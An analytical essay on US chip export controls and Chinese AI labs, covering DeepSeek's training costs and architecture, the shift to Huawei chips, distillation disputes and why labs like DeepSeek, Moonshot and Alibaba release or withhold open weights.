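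The technical report lists 2.664 million chip-hours for the main training run, 119,000 for teaching the model to handle long texts and 5,000 for the final stages. DeepSeek multiplied the total of 2.788 million by an assumed rent of $2 an hour and got $5.576 million.

The numbers for this run are at least consistent with each other, though some sceptics suspected that DeepSeek had secretly used more chips. Doing 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations in 2.664 million chip-hours means about 340 trillion operations per second on each chip, around a sixth of an H800's peak speed at 8 bits. That rate is believable and not especially impressive. DeepSeek saved computation mainly by needing fewer operations, rather than by running each chip unusually fast.

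The $5.6 million is comparable to the cost of another lab's final training run, but people compared it with the wrong figures. According to the technical report, it excludes earlier research and trial experiments on the model's design, algorithms and data. It is also based on an assumed rental price for the chips, so it leaves out what DeepSeek paid for them, along with salaries. The last stage of V3's training used examples from one of DeepSeek's R1 reasoning models, and the 5,000 hours don't include the cost of making that model. Ashley Lin and Lennart Heim's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (RAND, 2025) mentions more than $500 million invested in AI chips. Those chips lasted for years and served many projects, so that isn't the cost of V3 either, but it is a better figure to compare with another lab's annual budget.

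### From R1 to V4 and Kimi K3

R1, released in January 2025, has the same architecture as V3. DeepSeek trained it to reason at length before replying, using reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers. The company later said this additional training cost $294,000. But a model that writes thousands of words of reasoning for each question is expensive to run, so R1 moved much of the cost from training to inference and made the size of the cache more important.

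DeepSeek's V4 models, which came out in April 2026, need less computation and memory to handle long texts. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes two kinds of attention that the models use in different layers. One merges the cache entries of neighbouring tokens and then uses only the most relevant merged entries. The other merges far more tokens into each entry but uses all the entries. Both keep the most recent tokens uncompressed. With a million tokens of context, V4-Pro needs 27% as much computation per token and 10% as much cache as the previous model, V3.2. The smaller V4-Flash needs 10% as much computation and 7% as much cache.

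The training runs, however, did not shrink. The last column applies the same rule of thumb as before, so it leaves out reinforcement learning.

| Model | Total parameters | Active per token | Training tokens | Approximate operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 (2024) | 236 billion | 21 billion (8.9%) | 8.1 trillion | 1.0 × 10²⁴ |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 671 billion | 37 billion (5.5%) | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
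| DeepSeek-V4-Flash (2026) | 284 billion | 13 billion (4.6%) | 32 trillion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (2026) | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion (3.1%) | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10²⁴ |

The compute used in DeepSeek's largest training run grew almost tenfold in two years, while the company also kept getting more capability from each operation. DeepSeek estimated that V4-Pro was still three to six months behind the best closed models at reasoning.

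V4 also dropped the four-server routing limit. DeepSeek now splits the experts into small groups, or waves, so that the chips compute on one wave while the data for the next is still arriving. DeepSeek calculated that each gigabyte per second of link speed can support about 6.1 trillion operations per second without communication slowing the computation. By that rule, a chip running at the H800's full 8-bit speed would need about 320 gigabytes per second. The H800's internal links carry 200 and the H100's carry 450, so the American restriction does leave the H800 short of the speed it needs. Real workloads run well below full speed, which makes the shortfall smaller. Still, a company with slower links has to do this sort of calculation, while a company with better ones can often skip it.

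Alibaba had more chips than DeepSeek but took much the same approach. Its largest Qwen3 model, released in April 2025, has 235 billion parameters, 22 billion of them active. It trained on 36 trillion tokens, so by the same rule it took about 4.8 × 10²⁴ operations, 1.5 times as many as V3. That September, Alibaba released Qwen3-Next, which activates only 3 billion of its 80 billion parameters. Alibaba said that training it cost less than a tenth as much as training its older 32-billion-parameter model, which activates every parameter. Alibaba also replaced most of the attention layers with a kind that needs less computation and whose memory use doesn't grow with the length of the text. If scarcity were the main reason for such work, Alibaba should have done noticeably less of it than DeepSeek. Alibaba adopted some of the ideas perhaps a year later, but by then it could copy them.

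Moonshot's Kimi K3 fits even less well with the idea that the shortage forced Chinese labs to economize. Moonshot is smaller than Alibaba, has had more trouble getting chips, and has only a small share of the world's supply. Yet it evidently had enough to train K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026), which compares K3's launch with R1's, reports that K3 came very near the frontier and was not priced as a cheap substitute. K3 costs $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens.

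DeepSeek's prices are mixed evidence. At launch, V4-Pro cost up to 12 times as much as V4-Flash, a difference the company blamed on "constraints in high-end compute capacity", according to a Reuters report carried by Digital Pakistan. DeepSeek expected the price to fall once large Huawei systems shipped in the second half of the year. But it made a 75% discount permanent within weeks, before those systems were due to ship, and didn't confirm whether better chip supply was the reason.

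### Moving to Huawei

The clearest effect of chip denial on DeepSeek's engineering is the work of making its models run on Huawei's Ascend chips. Engineers have to rewrite the low-level routines in software written for Nvidia chips before it can run on Ascends, and few would bother if they could buy all the Nvidia chips they wanted.

The work began with inference. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) describes how to serve DeepSeek's models on a Huawei system of 384 chips. For V4, DeepSeek tested its wave scheme on both Nvidia and Ascend hardware. On 30 September 2026, DeepSeek released Ascend versions of six of its software libraries. Shan and Patel (2026) explain the partnership as a trade in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*. DeepSeek "cannot buy the compute it needs", while Huawei lacks a leading AI lab to prove its chips are good enough. Shan and Patel expect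 DeepSeek to use mainly Huawei hardware by 2028, or even 2027.

On 1 December DeepSeek published the code it uses to run V4.1 Flash on Huawei's Ascend chips, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). The system already handles a large volume of real users' requests, and it is fast. With inputs averaging about 98,000 tokens, users typically waited 277 milliseconds for the first word and then each received about 138 tokens per second, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek直击核心，交出了国产芯片最需要的命脉* (2026).

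Most likely, DeepSeek used Huawei's Ascend chips for some of the later work on V4 and Nvidia chips for most of the main training run. Fortune (2026) wrote that DeepSeek said it had used Ascends to train V4, but the South China Morning Post wrote at about the same time that leading Chinese models still relied on American chips for training. In June the same newspaper described the use of Huawei chips to refine a DeepSeek model after its main training as a breakthrough, and *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China's AI self-reliance* (Feng, 2026) added that Chinese chipmakers were struggling with training. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) describes this kind of refining, with all of V4's parameters adjusted on a large Ascend system.

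Unlike V3's advances, this work may never reduce the number of operations a model needs, but it does make DeepSeek less dependent on American suppliers. Beijing has wanted that too, and Shan and Patel mention pressure from inside China as well as from outside. But the domestic pressure would have had much less effect if Nvidia's best chips had been on sale.

### Brookings, RAND and the case for scarcity

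In January 2025, two days after R1's success caused technology shares to fall sharply, Brookings argued that the chip shortage had made Chinese labs more efficient because "scarcity fosters innovation". Engineers with plenty of chips can reach good performance by adding more of them, so they feel less pressure to use them efficiently. The methods Chinese engineers developed under the shortage will still be useful once China makes its own advanced chips.

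RAND's Lin and Heim replied a week later that every lab tries to be more efficient. By their figures, better algorithms have halved the computing power needed for a given result about every eight months for 12 years. They also argued that scarcity hinders research, because finding good methods means trying many that fail, and each attempt uses chips. If having less compute produced better ideas, they wrote, poorly equipped start-ups would lead the field. And the controls had hardly affected DeepSeek yet, because it had bought its chips while they were still legal to sell to China.

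Outside estimates put the training of GPT-4, released in March 2023, at about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, six times as many as DeepSeek's V3 used 21 months later. RAND's trend, in which the computation needed to match a given model halves every eight months, predicts the same sixfold drop over that period. V3 was better than the original GPT-4, which puts DeepSeek somewhat ahead of the trend. But the research group Epoch AI estimates that the computation needed falls sixfold each year, and by that standard V3 was behind. The normal rate of progress is too uncertain for one good model to show that the controls sped it up.

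Followers also normally improve faster than leaders, because they already know that the goal is reachable and can often read how someone else reached it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) looked only at the models that reached each level of ability with the least training computation, and found efficiency gains of 16 to 60 times a year. Chinese labs were mostly followers in these years, and would have been with or without the controls.

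The best evidence for RAND's view comes from Anthropic, which has ample chips and was not denied any. In December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of the company, credited better algorithms with a large part of the recent gains in AI capabilities, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). He also disclosed that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, some with far fewer, and said the company believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors. The disclosure covers only "most" of the models, so the largest may have used more, as Vladimir Nesov noted in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong discussion. But a company can plainly work hard on efficiency without being short of hardware, because it can use the computing power it saves on one experiment to run another.

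OpenAI's open-weight model of August 2025, gpt-oss-120b, has 117 billion parameters and activates 5.1 billion of them, or 4.4%, a smaller share than V3's. Mistral's earlier Mixtral activated more than a quarter. DeepSeek took the design further than Mistral, but within a year OpenAI had gone just as far without a shortage forcing it to.

Brookings and RAND are partly talking about different things, though. Scarcity could make a lab spend a larger share of its effort on efficiency and still leave it with fewer discoveries, because it can run fewer experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model of that second effect, in which

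software progress is proportional to (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

In this model, a lab with the same staff and a sixth of the compute makes progress 45% as fast. It would need more than four times the research labour to make up the difference. The exponents are rough guesses, but *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025), which models the relationship differently, also assumes that algorithms improve more slowly when investment in compute slows. Brookings would be right about the overall rate of progress only if the extra motivation outweighed a loss of this size, which seems unlikely for Chinese AI as a whole. It could still be right about particular techniques, such as those for coping with slow links.

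Liang Wenfeng's remarks fit this reading better than Brookings'. DeepSeek's founder has repeatedly named the embargo on advanced chips as the company's main problem, and has not described it as a useful discipline. In the July 2024 interview in which he discussed the price war, he also gave a different reason for working on efficiency. He estimated that the best Chinese labs needed about four times as much computing power as the best foreign ones to get the same result. He attributed a factor of two to model design and training methods, and another factor of two to poorer use of data. He wanted DeepSeek to close this gap. Liang therefore thought Chinese labs were still behind in efficiency nearly two years after the controls began. A chip shortage makes such a gap matter more, but a lab would want to close it even without a shortage.

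The company's efficient practices also predate the controls. In 2021 its parent, High-Flyer, saved money by building its A100 cluster from a cheaper version of the chip without the usual fast links, and wrote software to compensate. This was a year before the controls forced any company to use slower links. High-Flyer's engineers later reported performance close to Nvidia's standard system at about half the cost. Zhao and colleagues present V3 as a continuation of that work. 凤凰网科技 reports that Kai-Fu Lee, the founder of the Chinese AI company 01.AI, has also traced DeepSeek's skill with hardware to its background in quantitative trading, where firms try to make their machines run as fast as possible.

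Chip denial explains some of DeepSeek's methods well, especially its move to Huawei's Ascend chips and the way it divides work between chips. It probably also made saving compute more urgent. It does not explain why DeepSeek was good at this, or why labs with plenty of chips built such similar models.

### Borrowing a stronger model's work

A lab can also save compute through distillation, which means training its model (the student) on the answers of a stronger model (the teacher). The teacher's developer has already done the work of discovering how to solve hard problems, so the student only has to imitate the solutions.

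Most labs distill their own models. DeepSeek trained V3 on R1's reasoning. For V4, it trained separate specialists in fields such as mathematics and coding, then taught a single model to match them all. Alibaba said that distilling its small Qwen3 models from the large ones took a tenth of the chip-hours that the full training process would have taken.

The dispute is about using a competitor's model without permission. OpenAI, whose terms forbid using its models' output to build competing ones, said in January 2025 that it had seen signs of distillation by DeepSeek. That September, when *Nature* published its paper on R1, DeepSeek denied deliberately training on OpenAI's output but said the web pages it collected for V3 might contain text written by OpenAI's models. This explanation is plausible, because the web contained a lot of such text by 2024, but very hard for an outsider to check.

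In February 2026, Anthropic made a much more specific accusation, that DeepSeek, Moonshot and another Chinese lab, MiniMax, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and only about 150,000 to DeepSeek. It said DeepSeek had asked Claude to grade answers in some of its exchanges, and such grades can be used as rewards in reinforcement learning.

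The 16 million exchanges contain too little text to replace any lab's main training run. If they average 2,000 tokens each, they total 32 billion tokens, about a thousandth of the amount used in V4-Pro's main training. DeepSeek's alleged share would be about a hundred-thousandth. Reasoning and coding skills, however, depend heavily on the later stages of training, where a modest number of excellent examples can save a great deal of trial and error. Distillation probably helped some Chinese labs catch up faster, but it cannot account for V3's architecture or its low training cost.

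Distillation, too, would be attractive without a chip shortage. In March 2023, researchers at Stanford turned a small Llama model into a passable chatbot for less than $600, using 52,000 examples from an OpenAI model. Any developer behind the leaders has a reason to do the same. A lab short of chips has a stronger reason, because the examples are generated on the chips of the other model's owner, whether or not the lab pays for it.

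American labs and officials did more to prevent distillation in 2026. Anthropic, which had already barred Chinese-owned companies from its services, banned the accounts used for distillation and began sharing what it knew about their methods with other labs and the authorities. In April the White House's science office accused Chinese organisations of distilling American models on an industrial scale and promised to help American companies stop it. Beijing rejected the accusation. Companies can make distillation slower and more expensive by checking who their customers are and hiding a model's full reasoning, but they can't easily stop it, because a request made for distillation may look like an ordinary question.

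Distillation matters for safety because abilities and safeguards don't transfer equally well. Developers teach a model to refuse dangerous requests mostly in the later stages of training, and a student model learns only from the answers it sees. If a lab asks the teacher model about mathematics and code, the answers will teach the student those skills but contain hardly any refusals. Training on such answers can even weaken refusals the student had already learned. The teacher's guardrails, such as filters that block questions about weapons, stay on its owner's servers. Anthropic warned of this in its accusation, and although it has a commercial interest in saying so, the reasoning is sound.

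Along with R1, DeepSeek released six smaller models, based on Qwen and Llama, that it had trained on about 800,000 selected examples. They learned to reason much as R1 did, but DeepSeek left out the final reinforcement learning stage, which had rewarded R1 for being harmless as well as helpful.

A lab can avoid the problem by including refusals among the examples or by giving the student model separate safety training. Neither takes many chips. All of V3's final training, which covered more than safety, used 0.2% of the chip-hours DeepSeek reported for the model.

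## Did the shortage push Chinese labs to release open weights?

A lab that is short of chips can get more out of the ones it has, or it can publish its model and let other companies run it on their own chips. Most leading Chinese labs now publish weights, and several analysts attribute this to chip denial. The shortage probably makes publishing more attractive, especially for start-ups. But the labs had other reasons to start publishing, and Alibaba, which publishes more models than any other Chinese company, has kept most of its best models closed during the shortage.

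### Using other people's chips

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and promised to publish the weights later. Within 48 hours, requests had nearly filled its computing cluster. On 19 July, Moonshot stopped selling new consumer subscriptions and reserved its capacity for existing subscribers (TechNode, 2026). It uploaded the weights on 27 July, a day early, and from then on any company with enough chips could offer K3 to the customers Moonshot was turning away. Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* describes this as turning other companies' computing power into a competitive advantage.

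Running K3 takes many chips. Even if a host compresses each of its 2.8 trillion parameters to half a byte, the weights fill 1.4 terabytes, so holding them takes ten H200s with 141 gigabytes of memory each. Hobbyists can't do that, but a large American cloud company can. Publishing the weights therefore lets such a company offer K3 to users on Blackwell chips, which the controls bar Moonshot from buying.

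After publishing its weights, Moonshot has to compete with those hosts for paying customers, but a shortage makes this less of a drawback. Suppose, with invented figures, that customers want to buy 160 units of computing a day from a lab, and that other hosts will take 40% of that demand if the lab publishes its weights. The lab would still have demand for 96 units a day.

| Invented figures | Daily sales if closed | Daily sales if open | Loss from opening |
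|---|---|---|---|
| Lab with capacity for 100 units | 100 | 96 | 4 |
| Lab with capacity for 200 units | 160 | 96 | 64 |

The lab with fewer chips loses almost nothing, because it couldn't have served most of the customers who leave. In practice other hosts would also push prices down, which would hurt both labs. Still, the example shows only that a shortage reduces what a lab loses by publishing. A lab also needs a positive reason to publish.

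One suggested reason for releasing open weights is that domestic chipmakers can tune their hardware and software to a published model. Cheung and Wang (2026) emphasize this in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, an analysis for the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research institute. Such tuning would be valuable to labs that expect to depend on Chinese chips. But DeepSeek could have given its weights to Huawei privately, so publishing them mainly helps chipmakers that have no agreement with the lab.

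Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, doubts another suggested benefit of open weights, that outside developers improve the model for free. *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (Kotasthane, Pai and Reddy, 2026), a paper for the Takshashila Institution in India, cites an August 2025 interview in which Yang said that open weights do not help to improve the base model. He added that they do help to find customers, such as a start-up that builds a legal assistant on top of Kimi K2.

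The gain in adoption is much easier to document. Meinhardt and colleagues report that Chinese developers accounted for 17.1% of downloads from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, in the year to August 2025, against 15.8% for American developers. That September, Qwen overtook Meta's Llama as the most downloaded model family, and 63% of new modified models on the site were based on Chinese developers' models. By August 2026, Alibaba had published more than 460 models, with over 3 billion downloads and 300,000 derivatives, according to 钛媒体's *阿里开源Qwen3.8，千问大模型全球下载超30亿次*. A week earlier, Kotasthane and colleagues put Qwen's Hugging Face downloads at just over 1 billion, so the larger figure probably includes other sites.

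Downloads are a poor measure of use, since automated systems fetch the same model repeatedly, while a single copy can serve millions of people. OpenRouter, a marketplace for model access, counts traffic instead. Chinese open models' share of that traffic rose from 1.2% in late 2024 to nearly 30% a year later, and in one week of July 2026 its five most-used models were all Chinese, according to Fortune (2026). But OpenRouter's customers are mostly developers who shop around on price, so its rankings are weak evidence of what big companies or the general public use.

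The public still mostly used American services. American models received 93% of visits to the leading chatbot sites in August 2025, according to a RAND estimate cited in *Two Loops* (Luong 2026), a staff paper for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. Chinese labs did well when other companies could run their models but badly when they had to serve users themselves. A shortage of inference chips would produce that pattern, but so would foreign users preferring a Chinese model on an American server to a Chinese website.

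Publishing weights helps less with training. The Information's *Chinese AI Startup Moonshot Seeks More Nvidia Blackwell Chips for Next Model* reported that Moonshot was planning a much larger Kimi K4 but lacked the chips to train it. Outside hosts of K3 can't solve that problem. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, points out that limited chip access makes it hard to serve users while training the next model. Open weights may help indirectly here, by letting a lab devote more of its chips to training without driving the users it turns away to a rival's model.

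### The argument that openness answers the compute deficit

Cheung and Wang argue that Beijing is betting on open weights because China can't accumulate computing hardware as the United States does, and releasing models lets developers around the world build on them. They quote DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng as telling investors that China has only 5% of America's compute, which puts it two years behind. The quote comes from a text posted on GitHub. The 5% figure implies a gap of twenty to one, much wider than Rhodium Group's estimate of six to one. Either figure would establish a shortage, but not that the shortage is why labs publish weights.

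Cheung and Wang also mainly explain why the government tolerates and encourages open weights. They say that companies have their own reasons to release them, even without a push from Beijing. Their argument therefore supports an indirect effect, in which chip denial made openness more useful to the state, which then encouraged the labs.

Luong's paper, known as a warning about Chinese openness, describes China as a latecomer with limited compute that wanted wide adoption of AI and less dependence on foreign software. Luong calls it "an open question" whether China prefers openness or adopted it out of necessity.

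The paper's count of models, based on Epoch AI's database, is weaker evidence of necessity than it first appears. The cumulative number of Chinese open models rose more than tenfold between 2022 and 2025, from 32 to 337, while the American number rose less than threefold, from 213 to 622. But China's growth rate was so high largely because it started with so few models, and it added fewer than the United States did (305 versus 409). By Luong's figures, Chinese open models already outnumbered closed ones in 2023. For most of that year, Chinese companies could still buy A800s and H800s, and few of them had enough users to strain their servers.

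Founders' statements do not settle the question either. At the World Economic Forum in 2026, Moonshot's president, Yutong Zhang, said that the company "didn't have the luxury to simply scale up compute". But according to Fortune (2026), Zhang named a focus on fundamental research and efficiency as the result, not the release of weights.

### Other reasons to publish

Being behind is itself a reason for a lab to release open weights. In March 2024, when Kimi was still closed, Yang said that opening a leading model would very likely be irrational, but that labs that were behind might open theirs to stir things up, since those models had little value anyway. Sixteen months later, Moonshot released Kimi K2 with open weights. Kai-Fu Lee has said that Chinese companies in general share their models because they cannot win with closed ones.

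Chip denial may have affected openness most by prolonging the period in which publishing was a sensible strategy for Chinese labs, if the controls kept them further behind than they would otherwise have been. It is hard to estimate how much longer that period lasted, because the labs were already behind when the controls began and the release of ChatGPT widened the gap a few weeks later.

Chinese labs also had the example of Llama, which many of them first built on and which showed that a company could win a large following among programmers by giving a model away. Luong notes that Chinese companies had followed American examples before, starting open projects such as Baidu's Apollo software for self-driving cars after seeing Google and Meta publish their AI tools.

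Alibaba has a more ordinary commercial reason to release open weights. It runs China's largest cloud business, and a developer who builds on a free Qwen model may rent Alibaba's servers to run it. Its chairman, Joe Tsai, has said that open source drives demand for AI and that Alibaba expects to benefit through inference. He contrasted Alibaba with companies that only make models, which struggle to earn money from open ones. Alibaba's cloud revenue grew 34% in the year to the September 2025 quarter, and Kotasthane and colleagues credit much of the growth in AI revenue to developers who use Qwen.

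Start-ups without a cloud business can still gain attention, staff and investors from open releases. In a 2024 interview, Liang called open source "more of a cultural behavior than a commercial one" and said that contributing to it earned DeepSeek respect. Webster thinks other Chinese start-ups learned from the attention DeepSeek received that an open release could help them attract money and talent. The prestige of these releases also appeals to governments. Two days after K3's launch, the Beijing Municipal Government was promoting it on a web page as the world's largest open-source model.

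Chinese labs have another reason to release open weights, which is that foreign customers distrust them. Li Zixuan, a product director at Z.ai, said in 2025 that the company had to publish its models to enter the American market because "people just don't accept your API". With open weights, an American company can use a Chinese model without sending data to China. The coding company Cursor built its Composer 2 model partly on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Some Chinese customers also want to host models themselves. By March 2025, at least 72 local governments in China had installed their own versions of DeepSeek's models, and the military and the banks have obvious reasons to run AI offline. Both foreign and Chinese customers would still want open weights if Moonshot and Z.ai had more chips.

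The Chinese government encouraged open source before the US chip controls began. Its 2017 AI plan promoted "open source and openness", and its 2021 five-year plan supported open-source software. But Interconnects' *On China's open source AI trajectory* argues that AI was probably a fringe issue for the central government until DeepSeek's success in January 2025, and that companies trying to catch up had chosen the open strategy themselves. This fits Meinhardt and colleagues' finding that DeepSeek succeeded with little if any direct state support, and that Premier Li Qiang invited Liang to a high-level meeting only after V3 had made the company famous.

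China's leaders have since become much more explicit in their support. The State Council's "AI+" plan of August 2025 favoured open-source AI, and on 17 July 2026 Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that countries should encourage "open source and openness, cooperation and sharing". Several newspapers took this as an endorsement of open-weight models. The Strategist's *Some Chinese AI will go closed-source, but not all* points out that the phrase was the slogan from 2017, which also covers software, data sets and chip designs. Xi's next point was about security and control. In a statement from their meeting at the conference, ministers asked governments to respect companies' "independent choices" on matters like intellectual property, which leaves room for a lab to keep its models closed.

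### DeepSeek opened up before it had users to turn away

DeepSeek published its first models in November 2023, when it had almost no public following. It published V2 in May 2024 and V3 that December. V3's licence restricted redistribution and large-scale commercial use, according to Meinhardt and colleagues. R1 followed on 20 January 2025 under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, modify and resell the model.

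R1 made DeepSeek's app the most downloaded free app in the United States, and within days the company had to restrict new registrations. DeepSeek had already started publishing weights and loosened its licence by then, so an overload of users cannot explain either decision. Liang may have foreseen the overload, since he was already complaining about the chip embargo in 2024. But in the same period he attributed the company's openness to its culture and to his belief that closed models give only a temporary advantage.

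DeepSeek has kept publishing the weights of its main models since then, including V4 in April 2026. By then it was serving a great many people, and the shortage had become a good reason to continue, because DeepSeek has no cloud of its own and other hosts can absorb some of the demand that its servers can't meet.

### Qwen's best models have mostly stayed closed

Alibaba launched its first large language model in April 2023 and published the weights of a small version that August. It put restrictive licences on some sizes of Qwen2.5 in September 2024, then released the Qwen3 family in April 2025 under Apache 2.0, a permissive licence. The later Qwen3.5 family included eight open models, the smallest with less than a billion parameters, according to *Qwen3.5 Outperforms Bigger Models, Leads Vision Benchmarks*.

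Alibaba gives the name Max to its most capable models, and their history is quite different.

| Model | Date | Weights | Chip supply at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | September 2025 | Closed | US permits H20 sales, but Beijing discourages purchases |
| Qwen3.7-Max | Spring 2026 | Closed | US licenses H200s, but very few arrive |
| Qwen3.8-Max | August 2026 | Open, text only | Beijing begins to admit limited numbers of H200s |
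| Qwen4-Max | November 2026 | Closed | Some big internet companies have about 10,000 H200s each |

Developers began to worry in April 2026, when Alibaba released its third closed model. Catherine Thorbecke attributed the move to commercial pressure in a Taipei Times column, arguing that prestige doesn't pay for training and running models. The later Qwen3.7-Max was also closed, "like other top-tier Qwen models since late 2025", according to *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power*.

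Alibaba then changed course and said on 19 July, two days after Xi's speech and three days after Kimi K3's launch, that Qwen3.8 would be open. It had not yet published weights or test results, according to *Alibaba says Qwen3.8 is the world’s No.2 AI model* (Constantin, 2026). On 12 August it released the weights of a 2.4-trillion-parameter model, the first at the Max level that anyone could download, as 凤凰网's *阿里正式开放Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B模型权重* (2026) reported. But *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* explains that the open version handled only text, while the original also worked with images, and that the hosted version had extra features for commercial users.

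According to The Strategist, Alibaba was probably responding to Xi. The timing fits equally well with competition from Moonshot, whose K3 had just become the largest open model in the world and was getting enormous attention. Chip supply is a poor explanation because it had hardly changed since Alibaba withheld the weights of Qwen3.7-Max a few months earlier.

Qwen3.8 is the only Max-level model whose weights Alibaba has opened. On 16 November the company launched Qwen4-Max, which also has 2.4 trillion parameters, and kept the weights closed. It sells access through its cloud for $1.50 per million input tokens and $4.50 per million output tokens. This was a return to Alibaba's usual practice for Max models, although *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (Stan, 2026) contrasts the release with earlier Qwen flagships. *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals*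 (Deccan Chronicle, 2026) reported that Alibaba had promised smaller open versions, and on 4 December *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token context* (TechNode, 2026) reported the release of one with 35 billion parameters. Alibaba had already previewed Qwen4's architecture in another open model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, which the programmer Simon Willison described. The company evidently wants to protect its strongest trained model more than the design behind it.

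Alibaba usually publishes its small models and keeps the largest one for its own servers, which is the opposite of what the serving-capacity argument predicts. Small models take little compute to run, so a company that published weights to save its own chips would gain most by letting others host its largest model. Alibaba's choices fit much better with a strategy of attracting developers with free models and charging for the best one. According to Cheung and Wang, Chinese media described a dispute inside Alibaba in January 2026 in which engineers wanted to release all the weights and managers wanted more revenue from the API. Safety may also have contributed to the decision on Qwen4-Max, since it followed incidents that had raised concern about the cyber risks of open models, as Сизов (2026) reports in *Alibaba представляє нову флагманську модель штучного інтелекту*.

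Alibaba's supply of chips is improving, and its chief executive has said that it is training its next Qwen model on chips from its subsidiary T-Head, according to TechNode's *Alibaba uses its own chips to train next-generation Qwen model* (2026). Alibaba also closed Qwen3-Max and Qwen3.7-Max when it had less hardware, so having enough to serve Qwen4-Max could explain only why it closed that model.

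### Different choices under the same controls

The chip controls alone don't make a company publish its flagship model. ByteDance faces the same US rules as Alibaba and DeepSeek, yet it keeps its main Doubao models closed. It has huge apps in which to use them, and it doesn't need to give them away to become known. ByteDance has published a small model for describing videos, though, built on Alibaba's Qwen. That model was the most downloaded on Hugging Face in late 2025, so Thorbecke's claim that the company "has always kept its models closed" goes too far.

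Several other Chinese companies also kept models closed for more than two years after the controls began. Baidu's chief executive was one of China's most prominent defenders of closed models, and Z.ai's flagship was closed in 2024. All of them turned to open releases in 2025, after R1. The United States had put Z.ai on the Entity List four days before R1 came out, so timing alone cannot show which event prompted Z.ai's change. But Li said that R1 had changed the minds of Z.ai's leaders by showing that an open model could make a company famous and still bring in some business.

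Competition with DeepSeek fits the dates of the open releases better than the April 2025 ban on Nvidia's H20, the chip best suited to serving users. Baidu's open models, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Z.ai's GLM-4.5 all appeared within about four months of the ban, but Moonshot had already published a small open model in February, and Baidu had announced its change of policy the same month.

Labs outside China have made decisions about open weights for reasons unrelated to a chip shortage. Meta and Mistral published their models without facing chip controls. Meta had one of the largest stocks of GPUs in the world, but it was behind OpenAI and had little to lose because it didn't sell access to models. It later became less open, withholding its largest Llama 4 model and reportedly planning a closed successor, partly because Chinese labs had learned so much from Llama. OpenAI became more open in August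 2025, when it released its first open-weight models since GPT-2.

Kotasthane and colleagues conclude from such comparisons that scarce inference compute is at most a secondary factor. They point out that Alibaba has the most compute of the Chinese labs and also releases the most models, which is the opposite of what a shortage should produce. They are probably right about Alibaba, but a count of models doesn't show whether labs release their best ones. As we would expect if the shortage mattered, the labs with the least compute (DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai) release the weights of their flagship models, while Alibaba and ByteDance, which have much more, usually don't.

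The pattern has another explanation, since the companies with the most chips also have the most customers. ByteDance and Alibaba can sell a closed model through apps and clouds that people already use, whereas a start-up has to get noticed first. With so few labs, nobody can separate the effect of having chips from the effect of having customers. Even Moonshot was divided, as employees told The Strategist that the research team favoured open models while the marketing team wanted the revenue from closed ones.

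Kotasthane and colleagues also say that Chinese cloud providers have too much inference capacity. This is less convincing, because Moonshot probably would not have turned away paying subscribers if it could have found usable capacity quickly. They attribute DeepSeek's restrictions in January 2025 to poor planning for a sudden rush of users, which is plausible. That explanation is harder to believe for the limits DeepSeek imposed in November 2026, after nearly two years of experience with heavy demand.

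The shortage probably helps keep the start-ups' flagship models open now, because it reduces what they lose by publishing the weights. If Moonshot or DeepSeek obtained plenty of chips and then closed its next flagship, that would not be conclusive evidence of this effect, because a company that has become famous and has investors to satisfy may close its models anyway.

### Beijing's own export controls

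Chinese companies can publish weights only as long as their government allows it, and in 2026 the government began to consider limits. At a meeting convened by the Supreme People's Court in May, the legal scholar Chen Bing proposed three tiers of restrictions. Basic open-source technology would only require registration, frontier technology would face export controls and a security assessment, and technology central to national security would in principle stay closed. In July, Reuters reported that the Ministry of Commerce had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss restrictions on their most advanced models.

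On 16 October the ministry published a draft that would put export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. The Straits Times' *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) describes alarm among foreign start-ups and researchers who depend on Chinese models, but concludes that Beijing was only showing that it could cut off the supply.

The exemptions support that reading. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases or papers, which covers the Qwen, DeepSeek and Kimi models that people have already downloaded. It also exempts access through websites, apps and APIs. New open-source exports would go through a simplified licensing process, and the ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable.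 Until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

In August, Kotasthane and colleagues had forecast that Beijing would begin to restrict open models in late 2028, perhaps by delaying foreign releases or requiring licences for the most capable ones. The draft appeared ten weeks later. It is milder than their forecast, but it still requires a simplified licence, which officials could refuse for a model that worried them.

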